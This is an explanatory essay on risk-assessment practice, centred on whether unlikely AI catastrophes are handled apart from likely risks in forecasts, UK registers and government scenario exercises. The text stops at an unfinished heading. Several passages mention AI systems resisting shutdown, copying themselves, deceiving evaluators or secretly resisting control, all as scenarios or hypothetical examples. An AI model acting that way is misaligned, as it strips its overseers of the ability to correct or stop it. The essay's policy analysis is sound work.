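# Should low-probability AI developments be handled separately from likely ones?

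## What does it mean to handle unlikely developments separately?

In risk assessment, handling a development separately means listing it apart from the main forecast, assessing it by a different method, or making someone else responsible for it. The main forecast describes what an organisation expects to happen and is the basis for its ordinary plans and budgets. Governments, forecasting firms and AI companies all handle some developments separately, chiefly low-probability, high-impact ones, meaning events or capabilities that they judge unlikely within a stated period but very harmful if they occur. Specialists disagree about whether the practice makes decision-makers more likely to pay attention to such dangers or to ignore them.

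RANE, a company that sells risk intelligence to businesses, publishes some unlikely risks separately from its annual geopolitical forecast. When it released the forecast on 5 January 2026, it said in a press release (2026) that its forecasts "are not simply a list of the 'top ten risks'", and a week later it published a list of ten top risks as a companion piece. RANE's list (2026) mixes high-impact, low-probability risks left out of the forecast with more extreme versions of trends the forecast already covered. It gives no probabilities, and the numbering reflects neither likelihood nor seriousness. Only one entry, a Chinese naval blockade of Taiwan, is labelled a "low-likelihood, high-impact scenario". For the other nine, readers can't tell whether RANE thought the event improbable or an extreme form of something it expected. Two entries concern AI, one on a collapse in AI share prices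 and the other on a public backlash against the technology, and none covers loss of human control over AI.

The fourth entry soon came close to happening as written. RANE's *The 2026 Annual Forecast Summary* predicted that Israel would continue a campaign of attrition but avoid major escalations that might antagonise the White House in an election year. The entry instead described an Israeli attack on Iran that aimed to kill the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, followed by weeks of strikes and Iranian attacks on Gulf oil and gas infrastructure. On 28 February, 47 days after the list came out, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei, according to an announcement by President Trump reported in PBS's *U.S. and Israel launch a major attack on Iran* (2026). ACAPS's *Four scenarios for the US Israel Iran regional conflict* (2026) attributes a global supply shock, including shortages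 of fuel and fertiliser, to the war, which a truce paused on 8 April.

This single outcome does not show that the main forecast was bad, since a 10% event happens one time in ten. Sam Lichtenstein (2026), RANE's director of analysis, says in *Behind the Scenes of RANE's 2nd Quarter Forecast* that the firm had judged after the June 2025 war that another round of fighting was likely within the year. He has an interest in the matter, but if he is right, entry four was an extreme version of a likely event rather than an improbable one. A customer deciding how much to spend on preparing for it would have wanted to know which it was.

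### Probability, impact and expected loss

A probability means little without a time period. If an event has a constant 1% chance each year, and each year is independent of the last, its chance of happening at least once is about 5% over five years and 63% over a century. Forecasts about AI also rise as the period gets longer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. These probabilities are conditional on the pace of progress, and assuming slow progress the same experts gave 0.08%, 1% and 2%.

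Whether an AI catastrophe counts as a low-probability development depends partly on how the assessor defines a catastrophe, which matters as much as the period. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts and counted as catastrophic any outcome with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible damage. For AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with human intentions, the experts who rated it gave a mean probability of catastrophe by 2030 of 17% under current practice and 9% with cost-effective mitigations. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same year. Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their looser threshold, since one tournament required 800 million deaths.

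Official assessments often convert a probability into a likelihood band, a range of probabilities that all receive the same score. The UK government, for instance, scores likelihood from 1 to 5 over a period of two or five years, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. Bands are easy to use, but two risks in a band of 1 to 5% over five years get the same score even if one is nearly five times as likely as the other.

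Impact is the size of the harm if the development occurs, measured in deaths, money or some other unit. Multiplying impact by probability gives the expected loss. Mamuji and Etkin (2019), in *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2*, show that two risks with the same expected loss can have very different consequences. In their example, a community faces two risks, each with an expected loss of 1% of its assets per year. One takes 1% every year. The other has a 1% chance each year of taking everything. The community can live with the first indefinitely but may never recover from the second. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, had already objected to describing risk as probability times consequence. They preferred a full list of scenarios, each with its own probability and consequence.

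Loss of control is the AI catastrophe scenario that most often appears on a separate list. It means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. This definition follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), and it is broad enough to include an episode that engineers end after an hour. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which covers only cases where systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Every case that meets the narrow definition also meets the broad one, so loss of control in the broad sense is at least as likely. Two officials who disagree about whether loss of control is unlikely may just be using different definitions.

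### Four practices that look alike

Suppose a minister for civil emergencies must decide whether to pay for a plan to isolate and shut down an AI system that its operators can no longer control. Her officials put the chance of needing the plan at 2% over five years. The information she sees depends on whether they file this risk with likelier ones or separately.

Handling the development separately may mean only putting it on a separate list. The minister then finds its 2% probability and impact estimate in a different document from the estimates for floods and pandemics. She can still compare the risks if she reads both documents.

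Assessing unlikely developments by a separate method changes what their entries contain. The Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks*, a study of British practice by outside experts, distinguishes heuristic scores based on judgement, deterministic scenarios (often a worst case) and probabilistic analysis across a range of events. If officials analyse floods probabilistically but describe loss of control in a scenario, the minister reads about a data centre that nobody can switch off, with no figure to compare with the one for floods. The review says a key weakness of deterministic scenarios is that they "are not readily comparable across risks", and adds that risk managers routinely compare them anyway. AI companies make similar distinctions. OpenAI, for example, measures its Tracked Categories of risk at each covered release but only studies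 its Research Categories.

When unlikely developments have a separate owner or budget, the minister may never have to consider them. A science ministry, for example, might hold the estimate, pay for the plan and answer for it. This protects the plan from having to compete with flood defences for money every year, but nobody is responsible for checking whether moving money from one to the other would do more good. A separate owner can also work alongside the ordinary one. *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* (2021) proposed that the UK government adopt the "three lines of defence" that banks use, in which the units that run a risk, a central risk office and independent auditors all have a role. It also recommended that ministers include extreme risks in general resilience planning and the national AI strategy.

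When a risk is excluded, the minister cannot tell whether officials examined it and found it negligible or never looked at it. Exclusion differs from separate handling because nobody assesses the risk, but the two are easy to confuse, since "outside the scope of this forecast" can describe a risk that is on another list or on none. Mamuji and Etkin surveyed the hazard plans of all 50 US states and 13 Canadian provinces and territories, along with nine national risk registers, and concluded that many emergency organizations systematically underestimate risk, in part because they leave out rare events. As a partial remedy, Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding an "other" category for everything the analysts have not thought of and giving it a probability too.

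Real arrangements combine these practices. RANE's companion list is separate and uses a different method, describing items in narrative form without ranking them, but it has the same owner. In the UK, minister Dan Jarvis explained in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the National Risk Register refers to AI as a chronic risk, while loss-of-control scenarios are in the science department's AI risk register. Loss of control is therefore on a separate list from the National Risk Register, with a separate owner, but that list also covers the full spectrum of other AI risks, including likely ones.

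### Reasons for setting a risk apart other than improbability

Assessors also separate some risks from the main forecast because those risks are hard to measure, distant, slow-moving or unprecedented. A risk can be any of these and still be likely.

AI developments are most often handled separately because their probability is hard to measure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found that most empirical studies of the relevant capabilities do not discuss probabilities. The review instead grades plausibility, from "highly plausible" down through "speculative" to "highly implausible", and does not accept weak evidence as a reason to dismiss a risk. This is a reasonable way to summarise thin research, but it leaves a planner with an adjective for one risk and percentages for the rest. Kaplan and Garrick would have pressed for a number,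 because they held that probability expresses a state of knowledge and that when data run short "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". An honest estimate might be as wide as 1 to 40%, which would not show that the risk is improbable. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to the House of Lords, Sam Hilton treats high-uncertainty risks and low-probability risks as separate classes and argues that the UK's national assessment captures neither well.

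Distance in time is easier to mistake for improbability, because an event that is likely in the long run can be unlikely within a short assessment period. The Forecasting Research Institute panel also considered a smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and, assuming it does happen, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two medians, which is a rough method, gives about 15% by 2031. An official planning five years ahead can therefore fairly call the event unlikely, although one planning for 2050 should expect it.

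The UK Government separates slow-moving risks from sudden ones. Its *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 chronic risks, meaning continuing long-term pressures, which may already be under way. It complements a register of acute risks, meaning discrete emergencies. The distinction matters for AI because the Institute for Security and Technology judges in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that loss of control would most likely emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. A register built around sudden emergencies could miss a gradual loss of control, however probable it was.

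A lack of precedent can make an event seem improbable. In a foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor, reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". The Japanese attack seemed unlikely, but so did a Japanese war with the United States, and once Japan had decided on war the attack was no longer a reckless choice. The probability that mattered was that of an attack given that decision. Geologists made a comparable mistake about the 2011 earthquake in Japan. The Government Office for Science notes that experts had not thought an earthquake of that magnitude possible on that stretch of the fault.

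Some writers argue that even the most extreme AI risks are not improbable. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Toby Ord told the Lords that extreme risks, including unaligned AI, "are not low in their probability". His estimate of one in six for the next century covers existential catastrophe from all causes, so it does not give a separate figure for AI.

### The dispute over separation

Defenders of separate handling worry that likely risks will crowd out unlikely ones. Officials gain experience of storms and cyberattacks because these recur, and a danger with no track record falls below them in a single ranking. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that people attend to probable risks and may dismiss improbable ones as unrealistic, although great severity can make an improbable risk just as worrying. A separate list at least ensures that someone reads about the rare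 risk. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* goes further and holds that catastrophic and existential scenarios "merit different treatment and urgency". The Government Office for Science observed that experts often dismiss improbable ideas because their colleagues find them improbable. It recommended mixed panels and red teams, which look for weaknesses in a plan. Such groups are easier to run outside the yearly routine.

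Critics answer that putting unlikely developments on a second list leads readers to dismiss them. Schelling describes a further step in the confusion, the assumption that "what is improbable need not be considered seriously". Putting "unlikely" in a document's title encourages busy readers to make that assumption. Loss of control is especially vulnerable to this because, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, people in AI policy often treat it as speculative and close to science fiction.

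The opposite objection is that separation gives rare risks too much prominence. A vivid scenario without a probability can draw more money than its expected loss warrants, leaving less for more common harms. The Government Office for Science asked government to balance resources for high-impact, low-probability risks "versus any other risk", which is hard to do if the two groups have no common scale or budget.

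The two objections predict opposite errors, and each may be right about different readers. In January 2026, a shipping company that read only RANE's forecast summary had little reason to prepare for a war in the Gulf. A competitor that also read the list had a reason to prepare, but it had nine other scenarios to consider too, and the list didn't rank them by likelihood. Whether the competitor was better prepared on 28 February depended on whether someone there had to weigh the war scenario, entry four, against the forecast when setting the budget.

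## How do national risk registers treat unlikely AI catastrophes?

A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it considers serious enough to plan for, usually with an estimate of how likely and how harmful each one would be. The UK government published its current edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. It is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. Many of its entries are improbable disasters, and planners can compare them with likelier emergencies on a single chart. The government assesses AI itself in a different document, using a method that produces no probabilities.

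### How the UK register scores a risk

According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the current edition covers 95 risks, of which 87 stand alone and eight are linked scenarios. The lead department for each risk writes a scenario and estimates its likelihood and impact, and panels of experts from inside and outside government then challenge the estimates. Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious risks such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because malicious threats can change much faster. Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services, which officials combine into one score.

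Both scores run from 1 to 5. The table shows the likelihood bands, with sample thresholds for deaths and cost from the previous edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
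| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The highest likelihood band starts at only 25% because, in the words of the 2025 edition, "all risks in the NSRA [the classified assessment] are relatively low likelihood events". For example, the guide calls a failure of the national electricity network a low-likelihood risk with catastrophic impact, lists it among the country's most significant risks, and advises operators of critical sites to maintain working backup generators. It is on the same chart as a pandemic, which has a likelihood of 5 to 25%. The 2025 chart also had a civil nuclear accident in its catastrophic row.

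A low probability would not prevent AI catastrophe from being entered in the register, since some published estimates would fit on this scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates for 2030 are 0.08% if AI progress is slow, which would score 1, and 1% if it is rapid, which would fall on the boundary between 2 and 3.

The impact scale is less suitable because its top score begins just above 1,000 deaths. An accident that killed 2,000 people and a catastrophe that killed 20 million would both get a 5. If loss of control were in the top row, a planner could see that it belonged with pandemics and nuclear accidents, but would have to read the scenario to see how much worse it might be.

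### What the reasonable worst case leaves out

Officials score each hazard by its reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version they consider plausible after discarding what the guide calls "highly unlikely extremes". For river flooding, this is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill, although the guide says the real share could be higher.

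The rule makes sense, because if each department could pick the most extreme scenario it could imagine, nearly every risk would score 5 for impact and the chart would not help anyone decide what to prepare for. But the government does not define "highly unlikely" here. The 2025 edition reproduces the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use, which defines the phrase as a chance of 5 to 25%. That definition cannot apply to this rule, because many entries in the register are less likely than 5%. The guide even describes a total failure of the electricity network as "highly unlikely", and that risk has its own entry.

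The power failure stays in the register because officials list it separately from a regional outage, instead of treating it as the extreme end of one. The 2025 edition includes additional scenarios for a risk when their impacts would differ substantially or they would require significantly different planning. How officials treat an extreme case therefore depends on whether somebody proposes it as a separate scenario.

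Cyber attacks show how an AI catastrophe could be left out of a risk register. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a new entry for 2026 in which attackers break into one or more commercial data centres. Recovery takes days to weeks, and restoring the information could take years. The entry has a likelihood of 5 to 25% and a moderate impact, which allows for up to 200 deaths. Attackers can use AI to automate attacks and make them faster, according to the guide, and Defence Online (2026) reports that AI is making attacks more sophisticated and more common. An official writing the data-centre scenario could reasonably discard, as a highly unlikely extreme, a version in which an AI system carries out the attack without instructions and its developer cannot shut it down. Nobody would then have to estimate the probability of that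 version unless another official proposed it separately.

A scenario in which copies of an AI system are still running and must be found and isolated could reasonably have its own entry in a risk register. That work needs technical staff, legal powers and agreements with computing companies that an ordinary plan for restoring a data centre from backups may lack.

Officials have already had to widen their worst-case pandemic scenario, which they had based on influenza. Since Covid-19 they have extended it to all five routes of transmission, according to the UK government's 2026 report on the national Resilience Action Plan. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws lessons from the academy's review of the method, recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty. That would mean writing several for each risk, including some that officials now discard.

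### AI as a chronic risk

The larger obstacle is the division between acute and chronic risks. The register covers only acute risks, which need a sudden emergency response, and the guide lists AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance as examples of chronic risks. Chronic risks last appeared in the register in 2020. The 2025 edition explains that leaving them out makes the register more usable for emergency planners, and that governments usually respond to chronic risks by changing policy rather than by running emergency operations.

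The UK Government's Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025 argues that "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments" are less effective for chronic risks because these risks are so systemic and enduring. Officials instead gathered evidence on each risk, used existing scenarios and workshops to imagine how it might develop, and mapped its connections to other risks. The analysis describes each risk in a few pages and gives no likelihood score.

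This reasoning works well for climate change, because the climate is already warming and asking how likely warming is within five years would make little sense. It also works for some continuous harms from AI, such as biased decisions and fraud. Loss of control is harder to classify. If it happened gradually, as the Institute for Security and Technology thinks most likely, a chronic assessment would suit it, but a sudden loss of control over a powerful system would meet the guide's definition of an acute risk. The government has already treated loss of control as a possible emergency. It commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to prepare for and respond to such incidents, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026.

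A chronic classification would matter less if the analysis discussed loss of control, but its AI entry does not. The entry concentrates on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and describes these harms:

- biased or harmful outputs, and attackers who corrupt training data
- breaches of privacy and copyright
- disinformation, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse material
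- lost jobs, a smaller tax base, greater global inequality and higher energy use

For the longer term, the entry raises the possibility of an arms race that makes international agreement on misuse harder. A diagram connects AI to acute risks, including cyber attacks and the design of biological weapons. Nearly all the dangers in the entry come from people misusing AI or an economy adjusting badly to it. The closest it comes to loss of control is a remark that AI may advance faster than safety measures.

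The analysis also advises organisations on running their own workshops on chronic risks. It encourages them to begin with an exercise in which no idea is too improbable, but warns against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives" and suggests steering the discussion back if it moves towards either extreme. This is sensible advice for a discussion of skills shortages, but a facilitator who followed it in a workshop on AI might cut short the only conversation about catastrophe.

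Because AI is assessed separately from acute risks, its assessment is also updated less often. Since 2025 the government has reassessed acute risks continuously and can add new ones as evidence arrives. The Chronic Risks Analysis, which covers AI, is a snapshot that ministers plan to replace before the end of the current Parliament. According to its AI entry, the computing power used to train models doubles every three to four months. At that rate, it would have grown roughly twentyfold to fiftyfold between July 2025 and December 2026, while the entry stayed the same.

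The government does require a link between the two assessments. Whenever it updates the register, departments that own acute risks must show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to them and make them worse. The department responsible for cyber attacks, for example, must consider how AI helps attackers. The minister Dan Jarvis added, in the parliamentary record *National Security* (Parallel Parliament, 2026), that policymakers are encouraged at each update to look for linked and compound risks. These measures bring AI into the register wherever it aggravates a risk already listed, but they do little to bring in loss of control, which has no acute entry and does not appear in the chronic entry that departments are supposed to work from.

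The 2025 edition had no entry among its 89 risks for loss of control, meaning an AI system that people cannot control. The guide names seven additions for 2026, none of which concerns this risk: a cyber attack on water infrastructure, a cyber attack on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, a digital resilience failure, interference in democracy, disruption of the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas network.

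### When one assessment covered both kinds of risk

The UK government has not always assessed chronic risks separately. In older guidance, undated but now published as evidence by the Covid-19 Inquiry, it told departments to score them in the same assessment as all other risks. Because a chronic risk does not happen at a single moment, the government asked departments for a scenario in which the problem grew or shrank by a stated amount over a stated period. The examples of chronic risks in the guidance were modern slavery and child sexual abuse. A department could have treated AI the same way, for instance by estimating the chance that AI-enabled fraud would double in two years.

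Under the older method, a risk generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year, or credible evidence that an attacker had the intent and capability to cause it. Estimates of AI catastrophe tend to be above that probability. Even the lowest forecasting-tournament figure given earlier, 0.01% by 2030, averages more than 1 in 100,000 a year over any period shorter than ten years.

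Risks that failed the entry tests went onto a list of "risks under review", which officials were meant to revisit. A risk could be on the list because it was improbable, but also because its harm was too small to concern central government, a more likely risk had similar consequences, its description was too specific to assess, or there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it". The last reason could easily have applied to loss of control, but a lack of evidence does not show that a risk is improbable.

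Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that thin evidence makes any score misleading. The House of Lords Library describes both the likelihood and the impact of loss of control as uncertain, and a score of 3 on a chart can look like a measurement even when it is closer to a guess. But the register already shows uncertainty in two ways. Officials rate their confidence in each score, and lines on the chart show the range around each risk's central estimate. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new digital outage entry ranges from 1% to above 25% in likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic in impact. An entry for loss of control could have an equally wide range.

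A stronger defence is that planners do not need an entry for every cause. The government chooses risks that represent a wider range and prepares for the consequences they share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. If an AI system caused a blackout, the response would use the same generators and emergency teams as for any other blackout. This approach has a limit, which is why the older guidance required officials considering a new risk to ask whether it had "unique consequences not captured by other NSRA risks". Blackout plans depend on engineers being able to repair the network without interference. If an AI system were still interfering with the repairs, generators would provide temporary power but would not end the emergency.

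Officials would also have to decide whether loss of control was malicious. For malicious risks, they assess the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, and they look two years ahead. An AI system that resists shutdown might have the capability, but whether it has intent is disputed, and its developer may have meant no harm. The choice affects the score because officials look five years ahead for non-malicious risks. A risk with a constant 0.4% chance each year has a 0.8% chance over two years, which scores 2, and a 2% chance over five years, which scores 3.

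### A separate owner for loss of control

Jarvis was asked whether he would include loss-of-control scenarios in the next edition of the National Risk Register. He replied that the government keeps all its risks under review, and mentioned the science department's list of such scenarios. He did not promise to include them or give a reason for leaving them out, and he gave no likelihood or impact for the scenarios on the list.

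The register does not show that the government has dismissed the risk. The department set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to coordinate efforts against AI risks, and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, researches ways to keep systems under control. After the head of MI5, the domestic security service, spoke in October 2025 about AI systems that might evade human control, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told Parliament that misuse or loss of control "poses serious risks".

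A public comparison with other risks is missing. Two days after the 2026 register appeared, a minister and a senior official told a House of Lords committee why they disliked separate arrangements. They were discussing emergency planning in general, not AI. In the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Cabinet Office's civil contingencies work, warned that under a wholly distinct model people would see resilience as "a separate and distinct task" rather than as part of all their work. If the proposed new local bodies were created, he said, "people would simply pass on their responsibilities to that new structure". The security minister, Angela Eagle, argued that departments with specialist knowledge should handle the risks in their own sectors.

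Eagle's argument supports making the science department responsible for the risk of losing control of AI, since it knows most about AI. This is ordinary practice, as every risk in the register has a lead department. Hargreaves's warning applies to the lack of a shared entry. An energy official who finds a cyber attack on the electricity network in the register has a reason to ask what it would mean for power stations. The same official has less reason to ask about an AI system beyond its developer's control if that scenario is on another department's list.

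The public register of national emergencies leaves out highly unlikely extremes, but government advice for individual AI projects includes improbable scenarios. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, which helps departments manage their own AI projects, tells teams to identify as many scenarios as possible, "however unlikely they may seem". A team buying a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, for example, is expected to list improbable failures. The toolkit also encourages departments to keep a central log and share it with the science department.

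### Australia's trial of the UK method

An Australian study suggests what might happen if officials scored AI threats directly. Australia has no national risk assessment of its own, so the researchers borrowed the UK's method. They describe the results in The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article on the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. Sixty-four experts in AI and governance assessed five threats:

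- unreliable agents, which fabricate information or are not competent for the work people give them
- unauthorised behaviour, in which an agent pursues goals its user did not set or exceeds its authority
- misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safety measures
- access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons
- loss of control, in which a laboratory loses control of a model that copies itself, improves itself or escapes containment

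For each threat, the experts estimated the chance of "moderate" or greater harm to Australia within five years, meaning more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs. They then judged how severe the harm would be if it occurred. Access to dangerous capabilities ranked highest, with a likelihood of 40 to 50% and an expected toll of 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage a year. Loss of control had a likelihood of 10 to 20%. Depending on the threat, 78 to 93% of the experts considered current government measures inadequate.

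The researchers conclude that loss of control is comparable in likelihood and consequence to a pandemic as the UK assesses it. Both likelihoods fall in the same UK band, 5 to 25%, but the UK figure is for a pandemic that makes half the population ill and has a catastrophic impact, while the Australian figure is for any loss of control that kills at least ten people or does the equivalent economic damage. Ten deaths would score only 2 on the UK's impact scale, where "moderate" harm begins at 41. A catastrophic loss of control must be less likely than that whole range of cases, and it could be much less likely.

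The choice of experts may also have raised the figures, since people who specialise in AI governance probably worry more about AI than other risk analysts do. A British version could reduce this problem by having the same panel score AI and several familiar risks. It would also need clearer definitions. An agent that exceeds its authority and then resists correction could count as unauthorised behaviour or as loss of control, so two experts who agreed about the danger might record it under different headings.

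Even so, the study undermines the claim that loss of control cannot be scored by the method the UK uses for floods and terrorism, because the experts did give a range, far above the register's lowest band. To put the catastrophic version on the UK chart, officials would need to ask such a panel a narrower question: how likely is a loss of control that kills more than 1,000 people in the UK within the assessment period?

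## How do horizon scanning and scenario exercises treat unlikely AI developments?

Officials can score a risk only after somebody has noticed it. Governments look for new risks through horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that current plans do not cover. They then explore the more important ones in scenarios, or stories about possible futures. Neither exercise is meant to predict what will happen, so in principle both suit improbable AI developments better than a risk register does. In practice, officials can drop an improbable development at several stages or put it on a separate list of surprises.

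### From a signal to a scenario

The UK's Government Office for Science, in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), defines horizon scanning as the collection of "insights on emerging trends and weak signals of change". A weak signal is an early, ambiguous sign that something may be changing. The office suggests several routes from a scan to a decision, and a typical one has four steps:

1. Officials interview experts and search for signals.
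2. In a workshop, they identify the forces behind the signals, called drivers, and decide which matter most.
3. They write about four scenarios based on those drivers.
4. They test a policy against each scenario.

New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) warns that horizon scanners' biases can lead them to leave out important information. For example, an energy ministry official who thinks of loss of control as science fiction would probably leave out a report that an AI agent in a laboratory test had copied itself to another computer to avoid shutdown.

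Even if the official records an unlikely development, the workshop may still drop it. In *Definitions of 12 Essential Futures Tools and the Scenario Planning Framework*, participants plot each driver on a matrix of uncertainty against impact, then build scenarios from those high on both, called critical uncertainties. Eionet's *Horizon Scanning Guide*, from a European network of environmental agencies, includes a similar matrix. Improbable developments fit it badly because uncertainty is not the same as likelihood. If everyone in the room puts loss of control at 2%, they may consider the question nearly settled and score its uncertainty low. If half say 0.1% and half say 30%, the same development looks highly uncertain and goes through to the scenarios.

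Many practitioners keep a separate category, called wild cards, for surprises that have a low probability and a high impact and do not fit their scenarios. Wild cards do not influence the scenarios, but planners who have time use them afterwards to test whether a plan would survive such an event.

The Government Office for Science tells people who run these workshops not to limit themselves "to what seems likely or acceptable", and recommends brainstorming in which participants reject nothing as too extreme. But it also gives them the same caution about dystopian discussions as the Chronic Risks Analysis.

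### How 32 AI futures became five

The same office applied these methods to AI in 2023, working quickly to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes how the office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties: the capability of AI systems, access to them, their safety, how widely people use them, and global cooperation. For each, it defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, such as "more safe" and "less safe", which gives 32 possible futures.

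The office then compared every outcome with every other and eliminated combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. If experts decide that two outcomes cannot occur together, they remove eight of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways. Thirteen futures remained, and experts voted on them to help choose a final five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". The office did not select for harm at either stage, so the process could drop a very dangerous future for seeming implausible at the first stage or for resembling another future at the second.

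None of the final five scenarios combined high capability, access controlled by a few companies and weak safety, a combination that the office later made central. Experts had judged that high capability was most consistent with those two conditions and poor global cooperation. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", capability scored 5 out of 5 and safety 1, but anyone could obtain the models. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a few companies controlled equally capable systems, but safety scored 4.

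This may have been reasonable, because the experts also thought that weak safety fit best with open access. The full story of the Knife's Edge scenario also describes evaluators who suspect that the AI is hiding its behaviour from them (Government Office for Science, *Future risks of frontier AI*, October 2023). But a department that looked only at the scores would have concluded that tightly controlled advanced AI was fairly safe.

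The Government Office for Science listed more radical outcomes separately as "wildcards", which it considered "possible, but not likely, on a 2030 timescale". One was superintelligence, in which a system improves itself until it exceeds all humans at all tasks. The office noted that policymakers might want to consider it anyway because its effects could be so great. Other wildcards included a leak of a leading company's models, brain implants and a movement to protect the interests of AI systems. The list did not rank them, so a reader could not tell whether superintelligence deserved more preparation than brain implants.

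### AI Scenarios 2030

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced the set with *AI Scenarios 2030*, which it produced with the AI Security Institute and the science department. The new set adds labour displacement as a sixth critical uncertainty and renames some of the others ("safety" became "security"). The office scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, a scale that covers the outcomes it considers plausible by 2030. The table gives the scores for capability and security, and what each scenario implies for human control.

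| Scenario | Capability | Security | Human control of AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | Agents sometimes surprise their operators, for example by deleting emails |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Operators occasionally lose control of systems, some of which evade shutdown |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Systems generally act as intended, and people take part in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Systems generally act as intended, but people overrule them less and less |
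| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | The leading system secretly resists control and runs critical systems |

The Take-Off scenario has the combination that was missing in 2023, with a score of 2 for access. It also includes much of the old superintelligence wildcard. Automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Less than three years after calling superintelligence "not likely" by 2030, the office made something close to it one of its five main scenarios.

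The office gives Take-Off the same structure and level of detail as the four milder scenarios. An official who tests a policy against all five has to consider an AI system that deceives its operators, which the National Risk Register does not require. But the 2030 narrative stops before any catastrophe. The possibility that the system could disrupt national infrastructure or, in the most extreme case, pose an existential threat appears only in a short outlook to 2040, so an emergency planner would have to write that part of the scenario.

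Loss of control occurs in Open Frontier as well as Take-Off. In Open Frontier, AI progress slows, but rogue systems gather resources and coordinate large numbers of copies. Departments do not always use the whole set of scenarios. In a case study that the Government Office for Science includes as a model for others, the health department tested its policies against only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because all three assume advanced AI. It therefore considered the powerful deceptive system in Take-Off but not the less capable systems that escape their operators in Open Frontier.

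The 2026 scenarios expressly exclude estimates of likelihood, but the office still sorts some events by probability. It recommends a separate exercise on shocks, described as "preparing for low probability, high impact events". Participants ask what would happen if a policy failed, a trend stopped or something unexpected occurred. The office's example of an unexpected event is a positive one, universal support for AI safety standards. A team that wanted to examine a sudden loss of control would have to propose it, and would need some idea of its probability to know whether it belonged in this exercise.

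### What changed between 2023 and 2026

In its October 2023 paper, the Government Office for Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future AI could pose an existential threat, but added that many experts considered this highly unlikely. The office reported that some experts feared the debate would distract from more certain harms, and it argued that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient".

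According to the 2026 key findings, AI "could cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". The findings do not repeat the remark that some experts think this highly unlikely. The Government Office for Science adds that AI systems operating outside human control could do significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability.

The emphasis changed between the two summaries. A minister reading the 2023 summary would learn that existential risk was disputed and that many specialists thought it remote. The 2026 summary instead says that the harm is possible and that government action affects it, without indicating how likely it is. The two texts are consistent, since something that could happen may also be highly unlikely. They do not show that expert estimates rose, because neither gives a figure for existential risk.

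### A Canadian exercise that rates likelihood

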